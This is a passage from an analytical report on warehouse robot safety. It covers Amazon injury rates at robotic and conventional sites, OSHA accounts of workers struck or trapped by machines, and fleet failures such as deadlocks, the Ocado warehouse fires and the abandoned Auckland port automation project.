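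Assigning injured workers to light duties can't explain Reveal's result, because Reveal counts lost-time and restricted-duty injuries together, so moving injuries between the two categories doesn't change the total. It also doesn't readily explain why non-severe injuries surge during sales, unless managers are more eager to keep injured people at work in busy weeks. The 40% fall in severe injuries is therefore the least certain of the main findings. The higher rate of non-severe injuries is more certain because it also appears in the coalition's breakdown for 2021.

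The injury records also have gaps. In 2015 federal inspectors cited Amazon's warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, for leaving out 26 cases in ten weeks, a rate of about 135 a year. The site reported 214 cases in all of 2017. If omissions on that scale were more common at warehouses with robots, or at those without, they could create or hide a large difference between the two.

### Testing pace as the cause

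Reveal found that workers had to handle about 100 items an hour at conventional warehouses and up to 400 at robotic ones (Carrier Management, 2020). This difference doesn't prove that the faster pace causes the injuries at robotic sites. A better test is whether injury rates change when the pace changes and the robots stay.

Amazon came close to running that test in 2020. On March 18, early in the pandemic, it stopped disciplining workers for very low productivity, and in October it resumed doing so under a revised system. According to the Strategic Organizing Center, the injury rate at robotic centres rose from 6.1 in 2020 to 7.3 in 2021, while the rate at conventional centres rose from roughly 5.4 to 5.7. The robotic rate was therefore 14% higher than the conventional rate in 2020 and 28% higher in 2021. We would expect this pattern if enforcement matters most where robots make a very fast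 pace possible.

The coalition contrasts the 14% with the 54% difference in 2019, which makes the effect of relaxing discipline look larger than the figures support. The 54% refers to serious injuries, while the 14% appears to refer to all recordable ones. In 2020 Amazon also allowed unlimited unpaid leave until May, so people in pain could stay at home without penalty, and changed the work to keep people apart. The 2021 comparison also included more robotic centres and fewer conventional ones.

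Amazon's own analysts studied the same period in Project Soteria, which the Senate HELP Committee describes as the company's first attempt to establish what causes injuries in its warehouses. The team examined two policies that Amazon had relaxed during the pandemic, on discipline for slow work and on time off, and concluded that relaxing them had reduced injuries. It recommended permanent changes to both. Amazon's leaders refused, and according to the committee they redirected the project towards raising productivity as far as possible without increasing injuries. The team later made other proposals, including the longer gap between shelves.

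Amazon then had a second team review the findings. That team attributed injuries to workers' "frailty", and Amazon has since said the team had found the original analysis invalid. The company did approve a pilot project to study more frequent safety meetings for new employees.

Statisticians use the word "frailty" for differences in people's susceptibility that are missing from the data, although the committee treats the word as a way of blaming workers. Such differences could distort a study of pace in either direction. Workers who are already in pain may slow down before they report an injury, which would make slow work look dangerous. People who are easily hurt may leave fast jobs early, and the unusually robust workers who remain would make fast work look safer than it is.

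Differences in workers' frailty could be a fair objection to a study that simply compared fast workers with slow ones. The objection is weaker when a study compares the same workforce before and after a policy change, provided that mostly the same people worked in both periods. Pace can also still cause injuries even if some workers are frailer than others. If one picker's back fails at 300 items an hour and another's at 400, the first will get hurt sooner as the pace rises, but a limit of 250 would protect both.

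Project Elderwand studied only back injuries among pickers. It set an upper limit of 1,940 movements in a ten-hour shift and found that workers regularly exceeded it. With an hour of breaks, the limit is about 216 movements an hour. Pickers in robotic warehouses reported picking 350 to 450 items an hour. If each item takes one movement, they would reach the limit after four and a half to five and a half hours.

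Amazon rejected the Elderwand team's proposal for keeping workers within the limit and continued with "microbreaks", short pauses during the shift. According to the committee, these had been found to have no effect on strain injuries. A pause of a minute or so barely reduces the number of movements, so a worker who took several could still make far more than 1,940.

Neither project's conclusions distinguish sites with robots from sites without them. Soteria's findings on discipline and time off concern policies that applied with or without robots, and Elderwand's limit relates the number of movements to back injuries within one job. Together they support the view that pace causes strains, and that robots do harm to the extent that employers use them to raise the pace. But outsiders can't check the analyses behind these conclusions, because Amazon gave the committee so few documents. The projects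 show what some of Amazon's experts believed, and that others in the company disagreed.

### Current injury rates

Injuries and illnesses in US warehousing fell 5.5%, from 77,000 in 2024 to 72,800 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). The rate for injuries alone fell from 4.6 to 4.4 per 100 full-time workers. With illnesses included, the 2025 rate would be about 4.5, roughly twice the rate of 2.3 for private industry as a whole.

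The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage* gives a total of 4.8 cases per 100 full-time workers for 2024, made up of 1.5 lost-time cases, 2.6 restricted-duty cases and 0.7 others. Injuries without missed work are therefore more than twice as common as those with it, and the percentages of Burtch and colleagues imply that the total would rise even if this ratio were much lower. If those percentages held at a warehouse with this mix, its total would rise from 4.8 to about 6.7. This is a large extrapolation from one company's 2016 to 2020 data, but it suggests that a fall in lost-time injuries alone is no longer a good reason to expect fewer injuries overall.

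Amazon's own rate, which includes its delivery sites, was 6.0 in 2024. Amazon reported a 16% fall at its US warehouses for 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the national figures. In 2021 Amazon accounted for 49% of all injuries in the industry. If its share was still about half, a 16% fall at Amazon would by itself have lowered the national injury rate by about 8%, but that rate fell by only about 4%. Other warehouses may have become more dangerous, or Amazon's share may have shrunk.

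The two sources may also assign buildings to different industries. For 2021, Amazon reclassified 393 sites from warehousing to courier services, although the coalition saw no change in the work there. Nationally, cases among couriers and messengers rose by 11.4% in 2025, mostly because restricted-duty cases increased by 47.5%, while cases in warehousing fell. There is no evidence that another reclassification caused these changes, but anyone who follows only the warehousing figures could mistake a reclassification for an improvement in safety.

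None of the current figures separates robotic warehouses from conventional ones, but the 2021 figures do, and they give an idea of how much robots could matter. That year, warehouses outside Amazon had 4.0 recordable injuries per 100 workers, Amazon's conventional centres for smaller items had 5.7, and its robotic ones had 7.3. So about half of the gap between Amazon's robotic centres and the rest of the industry was already present at Amazon centres without these robots. Employers still differed in 2023, when Amazon's injury rate was almost three times Walmart's, according to The Nation.

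### What data would settle the question

To track individual warehouses before and after robots are installed, researchers would need to know when each site's robots started operating, when its light-duty programme began, and how many injuries it had in each category every month. They could compare these warehouses with similar sites still waiting for robots. They would also need injuries and hours for each job, because a site-wide average could hide a rise in injuries among pickers if injuries fell among people who used to push carts.

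To test the effect of pace separately, researchers would also need the number of items each person handled per hour. Amazon already records the time of every scan at its workstations, so it could link scans to injuries without collecting anything new. The data would need to include people who quit, because otherwise it would miss the workers most easily hurt.

Comparing robotic and conventional sites will get harder as robots spread. The coalition's 2021 data included only 14 conventional centres for smaller items, down from 20 in its previous report. Once nearly every such warehouse has robots, the few without them will probably be unusual in other ways.

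An experiment with the gap between shelves would avoid that problem, because every site in it could have robots. Amazon could assign some stations at random to a longer gap and leave the others unchanged. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two injury rates, *r*₁ and *r*₂ per worker per year, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

7.84 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) ÷ (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

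worker-years. For a fall from 6 injuries per 100 workers to 5, that comes to about 8,600 worker-years in each group. If each building had 500 people at its stations, the trial would need about 35 buildings for a year, or fewer for longer. That would be a large study for a university, but Amazon has hundreds of buildings and already has a way to space out the shelves.

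## What records of people struck or trapped by machines show

Most recorded injuries at Amazon's warehouses are strains, but the dispute over learned control is about collisions. OSHA, the US safety regulator, publishes short accounts of accidents in which machines struck or trapped people. In most of the cases below, someone had entered a machine's space to fix something or was in it when the machine restarted. None of the accounts mentions a trained model, so their direct lessons are about automation in general.

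### A software change that opened a closed area

On May 24, 2019, a worker was labelling pallets beside an AGV. The vehicle's software had excluded the area where she was working, but someone had changed the area's setting to "free", so the AGV put down a pallet of tiles there and pinned her between it and another pallet. A coworker tried to press the emergency stop on the back of the vehicle, "but it failed". The worker went to hospital with a dislocated and broken hip. OSHA's account appears in The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. It doesn't identify the site, which could have been a tile factory or a warehouse.

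The setting determined where the vehicle could deliver, so it was part of task control. It also kept the vehicle away from people, so changing it removed a protection. The account doesn't mention any sensor that might have detected the worker. An AGV that puts pallets side by side has to come close to objects, so it couldn't do its job if a protective field stopped it for anything nearby.

"It failed" could mean that the button was broken or that the coworker couldn't press it in time. Regular tests of the stopping circuit would address a broken button, and more buttons or a remote control would help if the coworker couldn't reach it.

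A trained route planner with the same permission could have delivered the pallet to the same place. A trained detector might have made the accident less likely if it had covered the delivery spot and been able to make the vehicle wait.

OSHA did not report that learning was involved in this case, but a model update can open an area in the same way. Suppose a fleet manager never sends vehicles to one corner of a site because its model rates that route as slow. Staff get used to the quiet corner and put a labelling table there. After retraining, the model rates the corner as useful on busy afternoons, and vehicles start arriving. Nobody has changed a setting, so there is no obvious reason to warn the people at the table.

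The edited setting is easier to check than the retrained model. An engineer can see that one area has changed from excluded to free, and ask who works there. A retrained model may differ from the old one in millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to an area of the floor. The operator can replay recorded jobs through both models, as with a detector, and send a supervisor to any place where only the new model sends machines.

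This comparison can miss rare behaviour. If the new model uses a new area once in 10,000 jobs on average, the probability that a replay of 10,000 jobs never shows it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

A fixed list of forbidden areas, enforced outside the model, would cover even the rare jobs. The AGV in the 2019 accident had such an exclusion until someone removed it. Whether or not the vehicles use learned control, such a list protects people only if someone must check the floor before changing it.

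### A second vehicle during a repair

On the morning of June 12, 2021, while an employee worked on one automated guided vehicle (AGV), another drove up and its forks hit him. He was taken to hospital with a broken leg. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* doesn't give the type of site or any other details.

Switching off a broken vehicle protects the repairer only from that vehicle. In a fleet, someone also has to close the surrounding area to the other vehicles, either with a physical barrier or through the fleet manager. The account doesn't record whether anyone did this, or whether the second AGV had a sensor that could detect a person at its fork end.

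There is no sign that learned control was involved, but it could have raised or lowered the risk. A model that predicts congestion might route other vehicles away from a stalled one. It might also learn that vehicles can squeeze past, especially if its training data don't include people, as is the case for the inputs described for Amazon's DeepFleet. Closing the area would protect the repairer in both cases.

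### Jams, sensors and restarts

The best-documented warehouse case is a death in December 2015 at a water-bottling company in Washington state. Driverless forklifts moved the company's pallets, and strips of plastic wrap often tore loose and hung from the forks. When a strip entered a forklift's detection field, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until someone removed the strip. It then started again by itself unless the worker had first pressed the emergency stop, which the manufacturer's manual required workers to do.

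According to *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), the victim was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the detection field, to reach a strip. Once the strip was gone, the forks came down and crushed him. Signs on the vehicle warned against standing under the forks.

The stopping system responded to the plastic as designed. The danger came from treating an empty detection field as if it meant nobody was near the vehicle. A conventional fix would be to make the vehicle wait after every obstacle stop until someone presses a button from a place where the forks can't reach them.

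A trained detector that ignored loose plastic would have reduced alarms, so people would have approached the forks less often. A detector that recognised a kneeling person could also have kept the forks up, though it should be able only to delay a restart, not authorise one.

An unexpected restart also killed Regina Allen Elsea, a 20-year-old worker at the Ajin factory in Alabama, in June 2016. After the assembly line stopped, she entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault, and the robot restarted and crushed her. OSHA faulted Ajin for lacking procedures to keep machinery from starting during maintenance, according to Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016). The usual procedure is lockout, in which workers cut a machine's power and lock the switch so nobody can turn it back on. Ajin and two staffing agencies faced more than $2.5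 million in penalties.

Lockout is harder when the repairer needs to watch the machine run. In March 2018 a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor and asked the operator to restart three robots. The worker watched two full cycles, then entered one robot's area during the third, and the robot struck and killed the worker (The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces the account). Someone who has just watched two identical cycles may feel able to predict the next one. That prediction would be less reliable with learned control if the robot varied its movements with what its camera detected.

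Other people were hurt while the machine was running or could still move:

- The Machine Record's *Employee Fractures Leg While Clearing Jam From Palletizer* describes an accident in January 2018 with a machine that stacks goods on pallets.
- A worker reached under a running machine in August 2018 to pick up plastic bottles, in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Crushed By De-Palletizer*.
- At a cheese manufacturer in February 2024, a palletizer's arm pinned an operator against a column. The employer thought that the operator may have gone in to adjust a crooked box, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Palletizer Machine*.
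- A robot pinned a worker against a conveyor in June 2017 while the worker was adjusting guide rails, in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot*.
- A robot's drive belt caught a finger in June 2018, in The Machine Record's *Employee's Finger Is Amputated During Maintenance On Robot*.

Better learning-based control might have prevented the jam, the crooked box or the dropped bottles, and so removed the reason to go near the machine. It would have done little to reduce the need to work on the guide rails or the drive belt, because machines need adjustment and maintenance whatever controls their movements. The main protection during that work is still to disconnect the power.

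In February 2019, a worker entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door behind them, and a robotic arm ruptured their intestines (The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*). The interlock was working, but it only prevents the machine from running while the door is open, so it no longer protected the worker once the door was closed. A sensor covering the interior could help, and in an enclosed cell it might not need a trained model.

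### Which accidents happened in warehouses

Several accidents certainly happened in logistics, but the records explain little about their causes. RecallCheck, a website that republishes OSHA's severe injury reports, has three:

- In April 2017 a temporary worker got off a clamp truck, a forklift that grips its load from the sides, and an AGV pinned the worker against it (RecallCheck's *Ricoh Logistics Corporation*).
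- In September 2021 a pole that an AGV was carrying hit a UPS worker in the chest, according to RecallCheck.
- In August 2024 a drive unit struck a worker who was walking on the robotics floor of an Amazon warehouse in Colorado Springs. The worker needed surgery for a broken ankle (RecallCheck's *Amazon Fulfillment Center*).

The Amazon report omits why the worker was on the floor and whether they were wearing one of the company's signalling vests. Amazon says the vest uses AI, so an investigator would need this information to determine whether learned control was involved. A model that predicted people's movements might have helped when the driver stepped off the clamp truck. The pole case involved a more ordinary problem, an overhanging load.

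OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 accidents from 2019 to early 2024 under the keyword "robot". Sixteen have industry codes for manufacturing, and only one has the code for general warehousing. In that accident, in January 2020, a "robot pusher" repeatedly struck a worker's feet.

The table sorts the accidents by main cause. The 2019 AGV accident appears twice because both the changed setting and the emergency stop contributed.

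| Main cause | Warehouse or logistics business | Factory | Site not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry for maintenance or clearing | None | June 2017 (probably), February 2024 | January, March, June and August 2018; June 2021 |
| Unexpected restart | December 2015 | June 2016 | None |
| Changed configuration | None | None | May 2019 |
| Failed or inadequate safeguard | None | None | February and May 2019 |
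| Too little information | April 2017, January 2020, September 2021, August 2024 | None | None |

Four of the five accidents that clearly happened in logistics have no recorded cause, so the public record contains little information about why accidents happen in the workplaces most relevant to warehouse robots. Because these cases aren't a random sample, the table can't show how common each cause is.

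### Counts of deaths and severe injuries

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths, 32 of them in manufacturing. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The records describe the type of maintenance in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) searched OSHA's severe injury reports and found that stationary robots mostly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. The table also includes the Ohio compensation claims that Suresh and colleagues studied.

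| Study | Years | What it counts | All robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | Deaths in the US | 41 | 7 |
| Sanders and colleagues | 2015–2022 | Accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports | 77 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Compensation claims in Ohio | 1,076 | 64 |

These numbers are small next to the 9,034 severe injury reports OSHA received in 2024 alone. If earlier years were similar, robots appeared in roughly one report in 900 from 2015 to 2022. The share may be this low partly because employers often don't identify the machine as a robot.

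The count also depends on what researchers treat as a robot death. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* cites an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, while Layne found 41 over a period two years longer. Layne read each account to confirm that a robot was involved, but warned that the search may have missed deaths because its keywords didn't include terms such as "AMR".

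Research on causes supports the emphasis on restarts. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) analysed 303 accident reports and found that unexpected activation accounted for over 60% of them. Errors in sensors and signals became more frequent in later years. Trained models could have caused some of these errors, but loose cables and dirty sensors can cause them too, so the trend isn't evidence that learning has made robots more dangerous.

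### Newer robots

Injury records lag behind the introduction of new machines. OSHA releases its severe injury data every six months, and Layne's count of deaths up to 2017 came out in 2023. The Amazon accident in August 2024 involved an established type of warehouse robot, so it is little evidence about humanoids or about autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) in shared aisles. A low number of injuries from these newer machines in OSHA's 2025 and 2026 data would be weak evidence of safety while the machines are still rare.

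*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events involving people and humanoids into twelve types. The most common was a robot falling onto someone (18 events), followed by blows from an arm or torso (15). Another 13 events involved movements caused by perception errors, the type in which learned control is most likely to play a part. These figures can't show how often humanoids injure people in logistics, but the categories would be useful on an incident form, because "struck by robot" alone could mean either a fall or a failure to detect someone.

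### What the records leave out

Severe injury reports contain employers' accounts of amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions. They cover only the 32 states and territories under federal OSHA, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*. The other 22, including California and Washington, run their own programmes. A broken foot treated without a hospital stay wouldn't appear in this data.

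The accounts are often only a sentence or two long. The Ohio claims have similarly short descriptions. In 55% of cases, Suresh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in a third they couldn't tell whether it had power. Keywords are also unreliable. OSHA's "robot" list includes a death from natural causes but omits both AGV accidents from 2019 and 2021, and even the February 2019 injury from a robotic arm.

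There is also no count of the hours robots work, which makes trends hard to interpret. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% from 2001 to 2020. If robots worked more hours by the end of that period, the risk per robot-hour fell even further, but nobody can calculate by how much. Comparing sites by injury counts alone can also make the site with the lower injury rate look more dangerous. Suppose one site has two severe injuries in 800,000 robot-hours and another has four in 10 million. The second has twice as many injuries but a rate of 0.4 per million robot-hours, against 2.5 at the first. Ideally the count would include only hours when people were within reach, since a robot alone behind a fence can't hit anyone.

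Injury records also omit near misses. If 10,000 robots each run 5,000 hours a year, they work 50 million hours in total. At one dangerous failure per million hours, their safety systems would fail 50 times. If a person was in the way during only one of those failures, the injury records would include only that one.

Like other injury records, these reports have no field for how the machine was controlled. The Colorado Springs report lists the injury, the body part and the industry, but not the robot's model or software version. It gives the source of injury as material handling and warehousing machinery "n.e.c." (not elsewhere classified).

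### What an adequate incident report would contain

Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number. To find out whether learned control contributed, investigators would also need:

- the software version, the version of any trained model, and every change to either, or to the site map, in the preceding weeks
- which functions used learned control, such as routing, detecting people or stopping
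- what the person was doing, why they were there, and whether anyone had cut the power or closed the area
- the robot's speed, commands and sensor readings in the minute before the accident, together with the fleet manager's instructions to nearby robots
- the size of any protective field, whether it detected the person, and what allowed the robot to restart if it had stopped
- the number of robot-hours worked at the site, and any near misses of the same kind.

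For the 2019 accident, these records would show who opened the area, whether any sensor detected the worker, and what "it failed" meant. If an accident happens soon after a model update, investigators could also replay the situation with the previous model. If the old model sends the vehicle to the same place at the same speed, the update probably didn't cause the accident. If it doesn't, the update becomes the main suspected cause. Investigators can't run this test if the operator has overwritten the old model.

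## How robot fleets fail as a whole

A fleet can be unsafe even if every robot stops correctly for people and obstacles. Stopped robots block the ones behind them, a sudden stop can cause a collision, and a person may have to walk among the machines to get them moving again. Conventional software can cause all of these problems, and the published accounts of the incidents below don't mention learned control. Researchers have tested learned control to reduce traffic jams, but mostly in simulation.

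### Four robots at a crossing

Suppose two aisles cross, each with one lane in each direction, and the crossing consists of four floor spaces in a square. Four robots arrive at once, one from each side, and each moves into the nearest space in its lane. The northbound robot needs the space that the westbound one occupies. The westbound robot is waiting for the southbound one, the southbound for the eastbound, and the eastbound for the northbound. None of them can move, so they are in deadlock.

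A protective stop doesn't help, because it can only halt a robot and all four have already halted. Each correctly treats the robot ahead as an obstacle. One could break the circle by backing up, but only if no other robot has pulled up behind it.

The jam then spreads. If a robot arrives from each side every 20 seconds, and each aisle has room for ten robots before the next crossing, the queues reach the neighbouring crossings in 200 seconds. There they block robots that were not going to use the first crossing. According to MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly*, small jams and minor collisions can escalate, and a company may have to shut a whole warehouse for hours to fix the problem by hand.

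Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, distinguishes three strategies:

- Prevention makes the circle impossible. For example, the fleet manager could admit only three robots to the four spaces at a time, and only when the lanes beyond are clear. One space is then always free, so at least one robot can move.
- Avoidance checks each move in advance and holds a robot back if the move could lead to deadlock.
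- Detection and recovery lets deadlocks form and then breaks them, for example by ordering one robot to back up.

Deadlock is a safety problem even though the robots are standing still, because a person has to enter the robots' area if automatic recovery fails. Clearing jams is already a common reason for people to be near the machines that injure them.

### Closing off part of the floor

Anyone who enters the robots' work area needs nearby robots to stay away. Stopping the whole fleet ensures this, but it also halts robots that are far away, which gives managers a reason to avoid it. In *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026) simulate a less disruptive response that closes only the area around a fault, which they call a dead zone.

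In the simplest version, a robot whose route crosses the dead zone drives in and stops there, while the rest of the fleet carries on. Alternatively, the robot drives around the edge of the zone and then resumes its route. The team proved that robots taking this detour never collide if the original plan always keeps them at least

*d* = 2*P* + 1

floor spaces apart, where *P* is the number of spaces in the ring around the zone. The detour can put each robot up to *P* spaces away from its planned position, so two robots can close a gap of 2*P* between them, and the extra space keeps them apart. A zone of one space has a ring of 8, so the robots must stay 17 spaces apart.

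The simulation below used 15 robots on a floor of 50 by 50 spaces. The fault occurred about a quarter of the way through each run, and nobody repaired it.

| Response to the fault | Jobs finished, zone of 1 space | Jobs finished, zone of 9 spaces |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet stops | about 50 | about 50 |
| Affected robots drive into the zone and stop | about 210 | about 210 |
| Affected robots drive around it, with the proven spacing | 74 | 38 |
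| The same detour, with roughly half that spacing | 120 | 75 |
| The same detour, with roughly a quarter of that spacing | 160 | 125 |

The proven spacing reduces output so much because the robots must keep it all the time, not only after a fault. Even for the smallest zone, only about five of the 15 robots could work at once. The tightest spacing allowed far more work, but with 25 robots it led to collisions in 3% of runs.

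Stopping the whole fleet looks unusually bad here because the stop lasts until the end of the run. Without it, the fleet would have finished about 225 jobs, roughly 175 more than it did. At that rate, a fleet with the proven spacing would finish more jobs only if this fleet were stopped for more than about two-thirds of its working time.

Letting robots drive into the zone reduces output the least, but it would be dangerous if a person were there, and the safety proof doesn't cover collisions inside the zone. This option is suitable when an object has fallen or a robot has broken down, until someone arrives to deal with it. Before that person enters, someone would have to switch off the robots inside and extend the closed area so that robots passing along its edge couldn't reach the person. Fixed rules are enough to handle all of this.

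### The fire at Andover

A robot fault, the building's design and decisions by staff all contributed to the loss of Ocado's grocery warehouse at Andover on 5 February 2019. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service reconstructed the first hour with the help of the company's camera footage:

- **01:41.** An electrical arc started a fire while a robot was charging. The building's detection system, which sampled the air, failed to detect it.
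- **02:15.** An engineer saw the fire, and staff tried to put it out themselves.
- **02:26.** The sprinklers came on. Staff later turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly.
- **About 02:45.** Staff called the fire service, having realised that the fire was still burning and turned the sprinklers back on.

Insurance Journal (2019) puts the call slightly earlier, at 02:34, and reports that the fire was so high up that firefighters had to cut holes in the roof to reach it. The next day Ocado told investors that the fire "was not contained as we believed" and that part of the roof had collapsed (Ocado Group's *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019)). The fire burned for four days. According to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*, it cost Ocado £100 million, and the company planned to cut 400 jobs. Ocado reported no injuries among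 its staff or the public.

A charging unit failed and set fire to the plastic lid on top of a robot, a simple fault that had nothing to do with how the robots chose their routes. Euronews (2019) reported that Ocado had used these first-generation chargers only at Andover, and that the lid served no practical purpose. The company removed the lids from its robots and installed more smoke detectors.

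The building then made the fire hard to fight. In a conventional warehouse, aisles separate the racks and give firefighters a way in. Andover's grids had no aisles because the robots travelled on top, and the building had no openings high up. Nobody could reach the densely packed goods where the fire was burning. In IFSEC Global's *Ocado blaze automated warehouses create new fire protection complexities says expert*, an expert criticised UK rules for allowing "enormous unprotected compartment sizes" in commercial buildings, whether or not they use robots.

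Staff decisions made things worse, but staff weren't responsible for the half hour in which the detection system found nothing. The fire service called the five minutes without sprinklers a significant factor in the sprinklers' failure. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019) concluded that firefighters could not have prevented the total loss of the building, given how the fire had developed. The first hour was therefore decisive, but the findings don't establish whether the building would have survived if the sprinklers had stayed on.

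Accounts also differ on whether the robots kept moving during the fire. IFSEC Global cites a report in The Times in which an unnamed firefighter said that robots were still moving when crews entered. Ocado maintains that a safety system stopped them as soon as the fire alarm went off, and the fire service was unaware of the firefighter's claim. Even on Ocado's account, the stop depended on the alarm, so the failed detection system may have left robots running near a fire for half an hour. A fleet manager could also stop robots when one stops communicating or a charger draws an abnormal current, and neither check needs a trained model.

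### The fire at Erith

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, and about 800 staff evacuated. The Grocer reported that 15 fire engines and 100 firefighters attended. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision between three robots on the grid. Nobody was hurt, the damage covered less than 1% of the grid, and the site was operating again two days later.

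The explanation that a robot collision caused the fire comes from Ocado. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) reported the next day that London Fire Brigade considered the cause still unclear, and the news coverage from that month includes no official finding. Ocado also didn't explain in its statement why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire.

Robots in a fleet can collide even when their brakes work. IFSEC Global gives a top speed of 4 metres per second for the robots at Andover. With a reaction delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a robot at that speed needs 4.8 metres to stop. If a robot 3 metres ahead jams and stops instantly, the one behind hits it at about 2.7 metres per second. The fleet manager has to prevent this by keeping the robots far enough apart. There is no evidence that this happened at Erith, where a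 wrong position reading or a lost radio signal could equally have been the cause.

Ocado says that its fire measures, many of them introduced after a 2019 safety review, contained the damage at Erith. This is encouraging, but the Erith and Andover fires differed in other ways that could have affected the damage. The Erith fire broke out on a Friday afternoon rather than in the middle of the night, and it may have started in a place that was easier to reach.

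| | Andover, 2019 | Erith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot or charger | An electrical fault during charging lit a plastic lid | Three robots collided, according to Ocado |
| Building | Detection failed, and the dense grid kept firefighters out | Sprinklers came on, and the fire stayed within a small part of the grid |
| Human decisions | A late emergency call, and five minutes without sprinklers | Staff evacuated, with no reported errors |
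| Learned control | No known role | No known role |

Learned control is not known to have caused either fire. Investigators traced the ignition at Andover to an electrical fault. A learned component could in principle have contributed to the collision at Erith, but nothing Ocado or the fire brigade said suggests that it did.

### The carriers that Auckland gave up

Ports of Auckland, in New Zealand, had trouble automating its straddle carriers, tall vehicles that lift a container between their legs and carry it across the yard. The project began in 2016 with a target date of late 2019 or early 2020, according to ChannelLife's *Ports of Auckland ends automation project and loses 65m*.

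In November 2020 an automated carrier at Auckland's port went out of control and hit a stack of others, and in June 2021 another hit a container because of a software problem (Freight News' *Voice of the workers scuppers port’s automation plans*). Scoop's *Common sense and international solidarity prevail*, which gives the unions' side, says each carrier weighed 70 tonnes empty and travelled at over 22 kilometres per hour. The unions had campaigned against the project, but RNZ's *Auckland port's automation scheme scrapped, Mayor responds* (2022) reports that the port itself had paused it over safety concerns after a carrier went out of control.

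The port abandoned the project in June 2022 and wrote off NZ$65 million, most of it spent on software. Management said it could not determine "when the system would be stable enough" to go live, according to 1News' *$65m down the drain as Auckland Port ditches automation project* (2022). The port planned to convert 27 automated carriers to manual driving.

The port's own explanation was that it had to combine equipment and software from several suppliers, reach a target level of productivity and show that the whole system was safe. Components that pass their own tests can still fail when combined, for instance if one supplier's software treats a carrier as stopped before another's has sent the stop command.

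An independent review put more weight on management. It criticised a weak business case, poor governance and the exclusion of senior managers from choosing suppliers and software, according to The Maritime Executive's *Review Finds Missteps in Failed Auckland Terminal Automation Project* (2022). The review examined how the port governed the project, so it can't show how much the technology was also to blame. None of these accounts mentions a trained model.

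Auckland's port could put drivers back into its carriers, but a grid warehouse with no room for people doesn't have that fallback. Its operator needs either spare capacity elsewhere or a way to run part of the fleet while the rest is out of service.

### How a trained model ranks the robots

Learned control might make jams rarer. Amazon's DeepFleet predicts congestion, and a system from MIT and the warehouse-automation company Symbotic decides which robots go first. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* describes how the second system works.

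A conventional planner computes paths one robot at a time. The top-ranked robot gets the best path available, and each later robot has to avoid the paths already planned. The ranking matters because a robot at the mouth of a blocked aisle may trap those further in if its path is planned first. If the planner ranks a trapped robot first instead, the one at the mouth has to back away to let it out. But 100 robots can be ranked in about 10^158 ways, so the planner can't try them all.

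A neural network proposes promising orders instead:

1. The network takes in the shortest path from each robot to its next destinations.
2. It produces five rankings of the whole fleet.
3. The planner tries each ranking and keeps the one with the best combination of short paths and few robots left without a path.
4. The robots follow the plan for five time steps, and then the process starts again.

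If some robots still have no workable path, a conventional repair step makes robots wait. This guarantees that they don't collide but not that they keep moving, so they can get stuck in the same kind of circle as at the crossing. With 120 robots on a map modelled on Symbotic's warehouses, the initial plan needed repair in 97% of planning rounds, compared with 99% when the rankings were random. The trained network therefore improves traffic but still relies on conventional software to prevent collisions. The simulated robots move in perfectly synchronised steps on a floor without people.

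The table shows how many tasks each robot completed on average in a simulation of 800 steps. The last column gives the best result from four other planners, none of which uses learning.

| Map | Robots | Random ranking | Learned ranking | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-style | 80 | 30.9 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| Amazon-style | 100 | 25.9 | 28.8 | 26.6 |
| Amazon-style | 120 | 21.7 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
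| Symbotic-style | 80 | 16.5 | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Symbotic-style | 100 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 14.0 |
| Symbotic-style | 120 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 10.1 |

The researchers report that learned rankings increased throughput, the number of tasks completed, by an average of 25% over random rankings in the same planner. MIT News also presents this as a gain over traditional algorithms, which the table doesn't support. The learned system did 7% to 13% better than the best of the other planners in five of the six tests and 12% worse in the other. When each method used its own best number of robots and planning distance, the learned system's advantage over the strongest alternative was about 6% on the Amazon-style map and 4% on the Symbotic-style one.

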